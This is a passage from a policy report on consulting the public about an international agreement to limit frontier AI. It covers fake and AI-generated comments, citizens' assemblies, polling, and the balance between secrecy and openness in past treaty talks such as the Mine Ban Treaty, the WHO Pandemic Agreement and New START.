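| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 36% of published comments |
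| What followed | A report that didn't show how comments had influenced it | A final roadmap six days after the call closed | A response that linked concerns to planned measures |

The American call for comments had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's ministry didn't attach its draft to the call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed and used the comments, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content without marking any changes. Australia gave people more time and more ways to take part, including a virtual town hall with 345 participants. The inquiry into the Robodebt scandal reported during the Australian consultation, which may also have made more people want to comment.

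Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed and consulted the public and acknowledged its comments, but that none had been "responsive". This seems harsh on Australia, where officials set up a temporary expert group partly because respondents had asked for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno could also assess only what governments disclosed. If an official seriously considers a comment but disagrees with it and publishes no reply, outsiders can't tell whether the comment was ignored.

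Respondents can be hard to classify. A consultant who writes in her own name, for example, could be counted as an individual or a firm. The Australian Government put the share of submissions from individuals at "over 20%", while the researchers counted 161 individuals among the 447 published submissions. Individuals would account for 32 per cent of all submissions even if none of the 63 confidential ones came from an individual.

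### Who answers an open call

Suppose a country of one million people is considering a research ban. A tenth of them strongly oppose it, and one in 100 of those opponents writes to the government. The other 900,000 mildly support it, and one in 10,000 of them writes. The government receives 1,000 letters against the ban and 90 in favour, so 92 per cent of the letters oppose a ban that 90 per cent of the people support.

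In a British consultation on AI and copyright, 88 per cent of the 11,500 respondents wanted AI companies to be required to get a licence whenever they trained on copyrighted work, according to Broadcast's *Almost nine in 10 respondents advocate for rights protections on tech*. Writers and musicians had an obvious reason to reply, and many of their organisations had campaigned on the issue. They may well be right, but the 88 per cent figure measures the views of those who responded rather than those of the British public.

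Letter-writing campaigns are a legitimate way for people with little time to take part, and officials can usually spot a template letter and count its signatures separately. Fake comments are a bigger problem. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had generated 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one college student had submitted about 7.7 million.

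AI makes fake submissions harder to recognise because each one can be worded differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model that is primitive by 2026 standards to generate 1,001 comments, which he sent to a federal consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments it received, and volunteers who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than guessing. Weiss told the officials and withdrew the comments.

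Governments have also started using AI to analyse consultation responses. Canada ran a 30-day consultation on its AI strategy in October 2025 and received 64,600 responses to 26 questions. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) reports that officials used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find common themes. All four developers have an interest in Canadian AI policy, so using their models to summarise complaints about AI creates a potential conflict of interest.

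The resulting report didn't give the number of people who held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* describes a keyword count in which ethical harms came up about as often as economic growth. This method is crude, because someone who writes that fears about safety are exaggerated still mentions safety, but it at least gave readers a number they could dispute. Some Canadian groups were unhappy enough with the 30-day consultation to start their own, the People's Consultation on AI, which drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*.

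Canada may not have needed AI models to process the 64,600 responses, which came from about 11,300 participants who answered fewer than six questions each on average. If the average response was 100 words long, one person reading 250 words a minute could read them all in about 430 hours, and ten people could do it in a little more than a working week. Negotiators could use AI to group similar answers and have people read a random sample from each group to check the grouping.

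The best protection against fakes and lobbying is to stop treating submissions as votes. A flaw in the cluster limit is equally serious whether one person points it out or ten thousand do. To learn how many people hold a view, officials need a random sample.

### How a citizens' assembly works

The organisers of a citizens' assembly invite people at random. Most refuse, and those who accept tend to be better educated and more interested in the subject than those who refuse. Organisers correct for this by stratification, drawing the final members from the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and other known traits. For an assembly on AI, they should also match the population's initial attitudes to the technology. If half the population is worried about AI but 70 per cent of the volunteers are, the organisers can still give half the seats to people who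 aren't worried.

Members then receive a briefing and put questions to experts who disagree with each other. They discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators, draft recommendations and vote on them.

The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis was a citizens' assembly for the whole world. Its organisers chose 100 points on a map using a lottery weighted towards densely populated areas. Local organisations recruited candidates near each point, and a second lottery picked 100 people who together roughly matched the makeup of the world's population. The members came from 49 countries and met online, with interpreters, for 68 hours over 11 weeks. Among other things, they recommended making severe environmental destruction an international crime.

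The assembly presented a declaration at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, before it had finished its own work. Governments had no duty to respond, and the declaration had little visible effect on what they agreed. A successor assembly on climate and food brought together 100 people for more than 40 hours before the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. Davies says it was better connected to the negotiations because its organisers worked with the Brazilian government. He advocates such assemblies, and does not report whether this one changed any government's position.

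A citizens' assembly has a modest cost by the standards of treaty talks. Paying 100 members an assumed $20 an hour for 68 hours would cost $136,000. Two interpreters for each of 30 languages, at $50 an hour, would add $204,000. Recruitment, moderators and internet connections would cost extra, but the total would still be small compared with the price of a data centre.

### One hundred seats for the world

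An assembly that mirrors the world's population has few members from the countries that build frontier AI, apart from China. In a 100-seat assembly, each seat represents about 82 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. The last column gives each place's chance of getting at least one member if organisers drew all 100 names in a simple lottery.

| Place | Population, 2025 | Seats in proportion | Chance of at least one seat |
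|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 million | 17.8 | Almost certain |
| China | 1,416 million | 17.2 | Almost certain |
| United States | 347 million | 4.2 | 99% |
| South Korea | 52 million | 0.6 | 47% |
| Taiwan | 23 million | 0.3 | 24% |
| Netherlands | 18 million | 0.2 | 20% |
| Estonia | 1.3 million | 0.02 | 2% |

Only 19 countries have enough people for a full seat, and together they would get about 68 seats. About 174 other UN members would share most of the rest. Taiwan, despite its chip factories, would probably have no member. The United States would get four seats, a quarter as many as China and too few to block a recommendation if the assembly needed a two-thirds majority. The members from India and China could block one by voting together.

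Members do not represent their governments, so there is no reason to expect them to vote by country. A farmer in Bihar may agree with a farmer in Iowa more than with a software engineer in Bengaluru. But an American senator could easily use the seat numbers to argue against the result. Members from China and other authoritarian states might also be afraid to contradict their governments in front of strangers.

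Other ways of allocating seats also have drawbacks. Giving every UN member one seat would require 193 seats and give Tuvalu the same representation as India, which has 1.4 billion people. Allocating seats by the square root of population would give India about twice as many seats as the United States instead of four times as many, but each Indian would then have less weight than each American. Allocating seats by population is probably the easiest to defend, because the assembly would only advise the negotiators and the countries with the chips will have plenty of influence in the negotiations anyway.

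A group of 100 is also too small to measure opinion precisely. If 60 members of a perfectly random assembly support a halt, the share of the world's people who would support it after the same briefing could be from about 50 to 70 per cent. The group would almost certainly include no leading AI researchers, so their knowledge would have to come from the expert witnesses.

### Assemblies on AI

Britain has tried two smaller versions. In 2023 the People's Panel on AI brought together members of the public for four days around the government's AI Safety Summit. They watched the proceedings, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. Davies, whose organisation was involved, says they could follow the subject well enough to contribute to the summit's discussions, but he does not claim that they changed its outcome.

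The second, a discussion of generative AI in schools commissioned by the Department for Education in 2025, had a clearer effect. Teachers used a set of materials to run it in their own classrooms, and more than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks. Davies says the pupils' concern for the relationship between pupils and teachers led the government to change its standards for AI in schools. Teachers chose to join, so the pupils were not a random sample. The discussion worked partly because the department that commissioned it also wrote the standards. No single body has both roles in talks between the United States and China.

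In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample larger than an assembly, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, and then ask the same questions again. They also survey a control group that had no discussion, to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of news in the meantime. Unlike assembly members, participants don't have to agree on a text.

In 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberative poll with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants were willing to let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations as long as the user knew about it. The organizers asked how chatbots should behave, which Meta needed to know, but not whether Meta should be allowed to build more powerful models. Davies reports that a coalition that includes UN agencies and governments plans deliberative polls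 on AI in more than 100 countries. The negotiators' critics should have a say in the questions for these polls, whoever pays for them.

The briefing would be the hardest part of a citizens' assembly on an AI agreement to get right. Scher and colleagues would tell members that superintelligence could cause human extinction, while Bryson would tell them that this is nonsense. A member who hears only one side will probably vote with it. Both sides should see the briefing in advance and be able to add a page.

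An assembly would be better suited to questions on which experts have no special authority than to technical ones, such as whether a ban should start at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. For instance, if governments cannot agree on whether AI has become safe, should the limits stay in place, as in the MIRI draft, or end, as Finke proposes? How much monitoring of researchers would people accept in return for a lower risk of catastrophe?

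### What polls can tell negotiators

Opinion polls reach more people than assemblies and cost less. Davies cites a 2025 KPMG survey in which 70 per cent of people thought AI regulation was necessary, with majorities in all 42 countries he counts. That may reassure a government that fears a public revolt against any rules. But "regulation" could mean a label on AI-generated pictures or a ban on training, and someone who wants the first may strongly oppose the second.

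Small changes in a question can also produce answers that seem to conflict. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. When asked who should regulate AI, people preferred the companies that develop it, but only 21 per cent said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. A lobbyist and a campaigner could therefore quote the same survey to support opposing positions.

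An autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who might accept licensed development with people who want a permanent ban. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the poll covered only one country, so it is weak evidence of public support for any particular treaty.

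Polls can be more useful for learning whom people would trust to run an agreement. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The MIRI draft would give the only two votes on its council to the United States and China, the least trusted of the three. Pew did not survey people in China, and trusting a government to regulate AI alone is different from trusting two rivals to watch each other. Still, negotiators planning such a council would have reason to expect difficulty winning support for it in other countries.

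A poll on the agreement itself should mention its drawbacks in the question. Pollsters could ask half of a sample whether they support an international agreement to limit dangerous AI, and the other half whether they would support one that let foreign inspectors enter data centres in their country. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of about four percentage points or more would be unlikely to be due to chance. If support fell from 70 to 65 per cent, a government could probably defend inspections to its voters. If it fell to 35 per cent, negotiators would know they had to explain the inspection clause.

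## When to consult, and what to keep confidential

Consultation takes time and works best when people can see what the negotiators are doing. Talks on an AI agreement would have limited time, because AI will keep advancing during them, and limited openness, because rival governments will not bargain in public over access to their military data centres.

At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, from threefold to sixteenfold a year, a compute threshold chosen at the start of an eighteen-month negotiation would be 5 to 64 times too high by the end.

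### How earlier negotiations managed time and openness

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel landmines. The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement is meant to prepare countries for the next pandemic. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Pandemic Agreement | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 1996 | December 2021 | April 2009 |
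| Target | Signature by December 1997 | Adoption in May 2024 | Completion by December 2009 |
| Result | Signed December 1997, in force March 1999 | Main text adopted May 2025, annex unfinished | Signed April 2010, in force February 2011 |
| Access for outsiders | Campaigners in the room | Open sessions, but closed drafting | Closed talks |
| Who stayed out | China, Russia, India and, in the end, the United States | The United States, which left the WHO | Every other country |

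The landmine talks began when Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within 14 months to sign a ban. Only about 50 governments publicly supported a ban at the time. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe the talks from inside the Red Cross delegation. Austria wrote a draft within weeks and revised it twice as governments commented, so the final conference in Oslo needed less than three weeks. Only governments that had already endorsed a comprehensive ban could vote there, and they could decide an issue by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus.

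Campaigners attended as observers, and at least four governments put one on their delegation. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), some of these campaigners negotiated the article on international assistance for their governments. Observers also helped to close a loophole. An older treaty covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so a manufacturer could claim that its mine had another main purpose. The Red Cross and the campaigners pressed for the word "primarily" to be removed, and Austria removed it. Human Rights Watch (2011), which helped to found the campaign and has reason to stress its role, says that civil society "largely set the agenda".

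The United States wanted to keep using mines in Korea, among other exceptions, and pulled out of the talks when it saw it would lose a vote. Germany pressed for detailed verification, but others thought this would delay a humanitarian ban or discourage countries from joining. The final text relies on states' own reports and on fact-finding missions. A senior source told Velin that this "loose system" made it harder to bring in Russia, China and India.

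At an expert meeting during the United Nations dialogue on AI in July, the landmine campaign came up as an example of how smaller states and civil society can work together against extreme risks. A landmine ban can do a lot of good without the great powers, because a country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers whatever China does. But a limit on frontier AI needs the great powers to take part. A coalition like the landmine campaign could write a draft quickly and put pressure on Washington and Beijing, but it could not inspect their data centres.

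The Pandemic Agreement negotiations had more detailed rules on access but gave outsiders less of it. WHO's *Modalities of engagement for relevant stakeholders* (2024) sorts these outsiders into five lists. Organisations on the first four, such as UN agencies and Médecins Sans Frontières, could attend open sessions and speak if the chairs allowed it. The 122 on the fifth list, including a biotechnology industry association and the consumer group Public Citizen, could only submit their views or speak at hearings. None of these organisations could join drafting groups unless the negotiators decided otherwise.

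Governments adopted the main text of the WHO Pandemic Agreement a year late and left the hardest question to an annex: how countries will share dangerous pathogens and who will get the resulting vaccines. No country can sign the agreement until the annex is finished. In September 2025 the negotiators agreed to a pilot that would let outsiders watch them draft it, subject to confirmation at their next meeting. Indonesia had proposed something similar on behalf of a group of 36 countries, and Brazil called transparency "a safeguard for trust", according to Knowledge Ecology International's *PABS Annex* (2025).

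Health Policy Watch's *Countries Criticise ‘Inadequate’ Pathogen-Sharing Draft Annex at Start of Text-Based Talks* reported that some governments had privately objected by November, and the pilot did not go ahead. According to WHO's *Report of the meeting* (2025), outsiders instead got a short open session each day, and the negotiators asked the secretariat to send them the latest text daily.

The annex missed its deadline in May 2026, and governments now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Outsiders can hardly have caused the delay, since they were not present at the negotiations. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* traces the deadlock to a dispute between governments, which closed drafting did not make easier to settle. Developing countries want enforceable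 contracts that guarantee them vaccines in return for their pathogen data, and developed countries have resisted.

Secrecy was more useful in the New START talks. The United States first proposed a limit of 1,100 missile launchers but was ready to accept 800 by November 2009, according to leaked cables summarised in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011). If Russia had known in April that the United States would accept 800, it would have had little reason to offer anything in return. The public did know the range within which the limit would fall, because the two presidents had announced it in July.

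New START took a year to negotiate. In the US State Department's *Briefing on New START With the Russian Federation Via Teleconference* (2010), the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, attributed this speed partly to the two sides' 15 years of experience with the earlier START treaty, which had taken nine years to negotiate. AI negotiators would have no inspection system to build on, so they should not expect to match New START's pace.

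Even with that experience, the negotiators missed their deadline. A White House official asked Gottemoeller why she couldn't just "get it done", and she had to explain that inspection procedures take time to work out, according to NTI's *Rose Gottemoeller on her new book, Negotiating the New START Treaty*. The old treaty expired in December 2009, and neither country could inspect the other's missiles under a treaty for about 16 months. They could have avoided the gap by extending the old treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* points out.

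Secrecy also made senators suspicious. American and Russian officials disagreed in public about what the treaty meant for missile defence, and Holmes (2010) argued in *New START negotiations* that senators had a right to see the negotiating record. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Secret Russian Deal on New START* reported that Gottemoeller had to assure them there were no "backroom deals".

Reif (2010), in *Sharing New START's Negotiating Record Is Unwarranted*, argued against giving senators the treaty's negotiating record, citing a Senate committee's 1988 conclusion that routine access to such records would "inhibit candor during future negotiations". The administration instead gave senators a summary of the talks on missile defence and answered nearly 1,000 written questions. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Negotiators of an AI agreement could use the same compromise,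 keeping the record closed but explaining any clause that the parties describe differently.

### What negotiators could draft in public

Most of an AI agreement would contain nothing that helps a cheat or a spy.

| Clause | Drafting | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and definitions | Open | Every draft |
| Rights and appeals | Open | Every draft |
| Benefit-sharing, such as access to models and chips | Open | Every draft |
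| Exemptions | Open | Every draft, and which government asked for each exemption |
| Thresholds | Open on the method, closed on the final bargaining | The evidence, and the figure before the final reading |
| Inspection details | Closed, with vetted experts | The general rules and the experts' opinion |
| Intelligence-sharing | Closed, with vetted experts on the safeguards | That it exists, and its legal limits |

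Some inspection rules would have to be public and others confidential. The public should know whether officials may search a technician leaving a suspected data centre and how she can complain, but the power reading that triggers the search should stay secret, since an operator who knew it could keep power use just below that level.

Governments also need to keep some secrets longer than others. A government's fallback offer matters much less once the treaty is signed, while the location of a military data centre stays sensitive for as long as the chips are there. Governments could open the record of their offers after, say, ten years and keep the site lists closed. Diplomats might still be a little less frank if they knew historians would read their words.

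Independent experts could check the confidential clauses, but governments could use security vetting to keep critics out. To make this harder, national science academies might nominate 40 people and let the United States and China each reject up to ten without giving a reason, which would leave at least 20. These experts would read the inspection text, observe industry trial inspections, and publish an opinion on whether inspectors could catch a large banned training run. Members who disagreed could add a dissent.

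*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the pandemic negotiators planned a session with laboratories for October 2026 to consult specialists on a specific question. Those talks are only a partial precedent for AI negotiations because they involve fewer military secrets.

### An illustrative 18-month schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes that the United States and China negotiate the core limits in a closed group while wider talks deal with the rest.

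| Months | Stage | Who is consulted | Clauses | Right | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public mandate | Parliaments and states outside the talks | Scope, deadline, access rules | Two weeks to comment | Published mandate that lists the closed clauses |
| 2–4 | Early hearings | Affected groups, companies, a citizens' assembly | Purpose, rights, benefit-sharing, exemptions | Speak and propose wording | Recordings, submissions and a log of private meetings |
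| 5–7 | First draft | Researchers' associations, trade unions, lawyers | Appeals and interviews | Seats in the drafting group for these clauses | Draft published in month 7, with closed passages marked |
| 8–9 | Comment period | Anyone | All published clauses | Comment in writing | Comments published and grouped by argument |
| 10–11 | Reasoned reply | Everyone who commented | All clauses that drew comments | An answer to each main argument | Revised draft that explains each change |
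| 2–17 | Closed work | Vetted experts | Inspections, intelligence-sharing, thresholds | Read the text and advise | Unclassified opinion in month 17 |
| 18 | Final reading | Observers | Everything except closed annexes | Attend and speak, but not vote | Recorded votes and a list of late changes |

Suppose that at a hearing in month 3, a students' association asks for an exemption from prior approval for university training runs of up to 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the first draft includes it. In month 8 an engineer points out that 34 such runs add up to more than 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, so a developer could train a banned model in stages and claim the exemption for each one. The reply in month 11 keeps the exemption but adds that no exempt run may continue from another exempt run's weights, so the students and the engineer can both see how their comments affected the text.

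Governments could also hold their own forums during the comment period. Canada invited about 200 people to one in March 2023, just over a month after the first draft of the Pandemic Agreement came out, according to *Negotiation of new international health law on intellectual property, technology transfer*.

The first draft should explain how to calculate the compute threshold but leave the figure blank. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a figure set in month 7 would be about 2.7 times too high by month 18.

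### A six-month emergency agreement

After a serious AI incident, governments might want an agreement within six months. An agreement made that quickly would have to be narrower, perhaps a freeze on the largest training runs, with inspectors at the biggest data centres. Limits on research should wait, because they affect individuals most and so need the most consultation.

| Stage | 18-month agreement | Six-month agreement |
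|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Month 1, with two weeks for comment | Week 1, published without prior comment |
| Hearings | Three months | Two days in month 1, on the freeze and its exemptions |
| Draft and comments | Two months for comments on everything published | Two weeks in month 5 to report errors |
| Reply | Answers to all the main arguments | A list of corrected errors |
| Vetted experts | 16 months, on all inspections | Five months, on the biggest sites only |
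| Final reading | Open to observers | Open to observers, in month 6 |
| Full consultation | Before signature | From three months after entry into force, for nine months |

Signing in month 6 would not put the freeze into effect. New START entered into force ten months after it was signed, and the Mine Ban Treaty took fifteen months. The Mine Ban Treaty allowed states that ratified early to declare that they would apply its core prohibitions provisionally in the meantime. An emergency agreement could let states apply its limits provisionally from the day they sign, but then the countdown to the review should start that day too. Otherwise people could live under the limits for a year or more before anyone asked them about the rules.

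The review would repeat the hearings, comment period and reasoned reply from the longer schedule, and end with a conference of the parties a year after the countdown began. The Mine Ban Treaty scheduled its first review conference for five years after entry into force. After a wait that long, even threefold progress a year would make a compute threshold 243 times too high.

Governments might also put off the review indefinitely, as the pandemic annex suggests. To prevent this, any clause that restricts individuals, such as a duty to attend interviews, could expire after 18 months unless the parties renew it after the review. The freeze itself should continue, or a government that wanted to resume racing could end it by stalling the review.

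### Would consultation cause delay?

In the 18-month schedule, consultation takes the ten months from the first hearing to the reply, while the closed work on inspections takes sixteen. The two run at the same time, so consultation could overrun by six months before it delayed the final reading. Sixteen months may well be too short for the inspection work, because New START took a year even with a tested system to build on. If the inspection work takes longer, consultation could overrun by more than six months without causing a delay.

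A government that wants to stall could still use the comments as an excuse. A fixed deadline and a two-thirds rule, as in Oslo, would help with clauses on rights or benefit-sharing, but not with the core limits, which need the consent of both the United States and China.

### Would it be a token exercise?

The pandemic talks give good reason to worry. In *Civil society must be inside the room for the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a promoted opinion article in The Brussels Times, two campaigners complained that they got thirty minutes a day to make statements and then had to leave. They accepted that some talks must be closed, but said that nearly all the official sessions were closed. Campaign groups wrote in a letter, *Concerns Over Bureau’s Text on PABS Annex*, that in January 2026 they did not formally receive new proposals from the officials leading the talks. Two months earlier, the negotiators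 had asked the secretariat to share the text every day.

The negotiators could drop the observer pilot easily because they had left themselves a chance to reconsider it. Negotiators of an AI agreement should write the access rules into the mandate and require a recorded vote to change them, so that governments that object must do so in public. They should also keep any open clause out of the final reading until outsiders have had the wording for at least five days.

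A government could follow all these rules and still change nothing. The reasoned reply would not prevent that, but it would give critics a published explanation to challenge.

### Could it reopen a bargain between rivals?

Suppose China accepts twenty inspections a year in return for relief from American export controls on chips. During the comment period, American data-centre owners object to the inspections, and the US government asks to halve the number. China might then withdraw its offer. To avoid this, the mandate could require a reply to comments on the core bargain but allow them to change the text only if both countries agree. The drawback is that consultation would have the least effect on the clauses the two powers care about most.

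The US Senate expressed its doubts about New START without reopening the treaty. In December 2010 it rejected, by 59 votes to 37, an amendment to the preamble that would have required new talks with Russia. Instead, it attached conditions to its own approval. Governments could likewise record how they interpret, for example, a clause on appeals, as long as they did not change the limits or inspections.

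Keeping the whole text secret would protect the bargain only briefly, because the Senate would have to see a treaty before voting on it. If 34 senators share an objection, negotiators would do better to hear it in month 8 than after signing.
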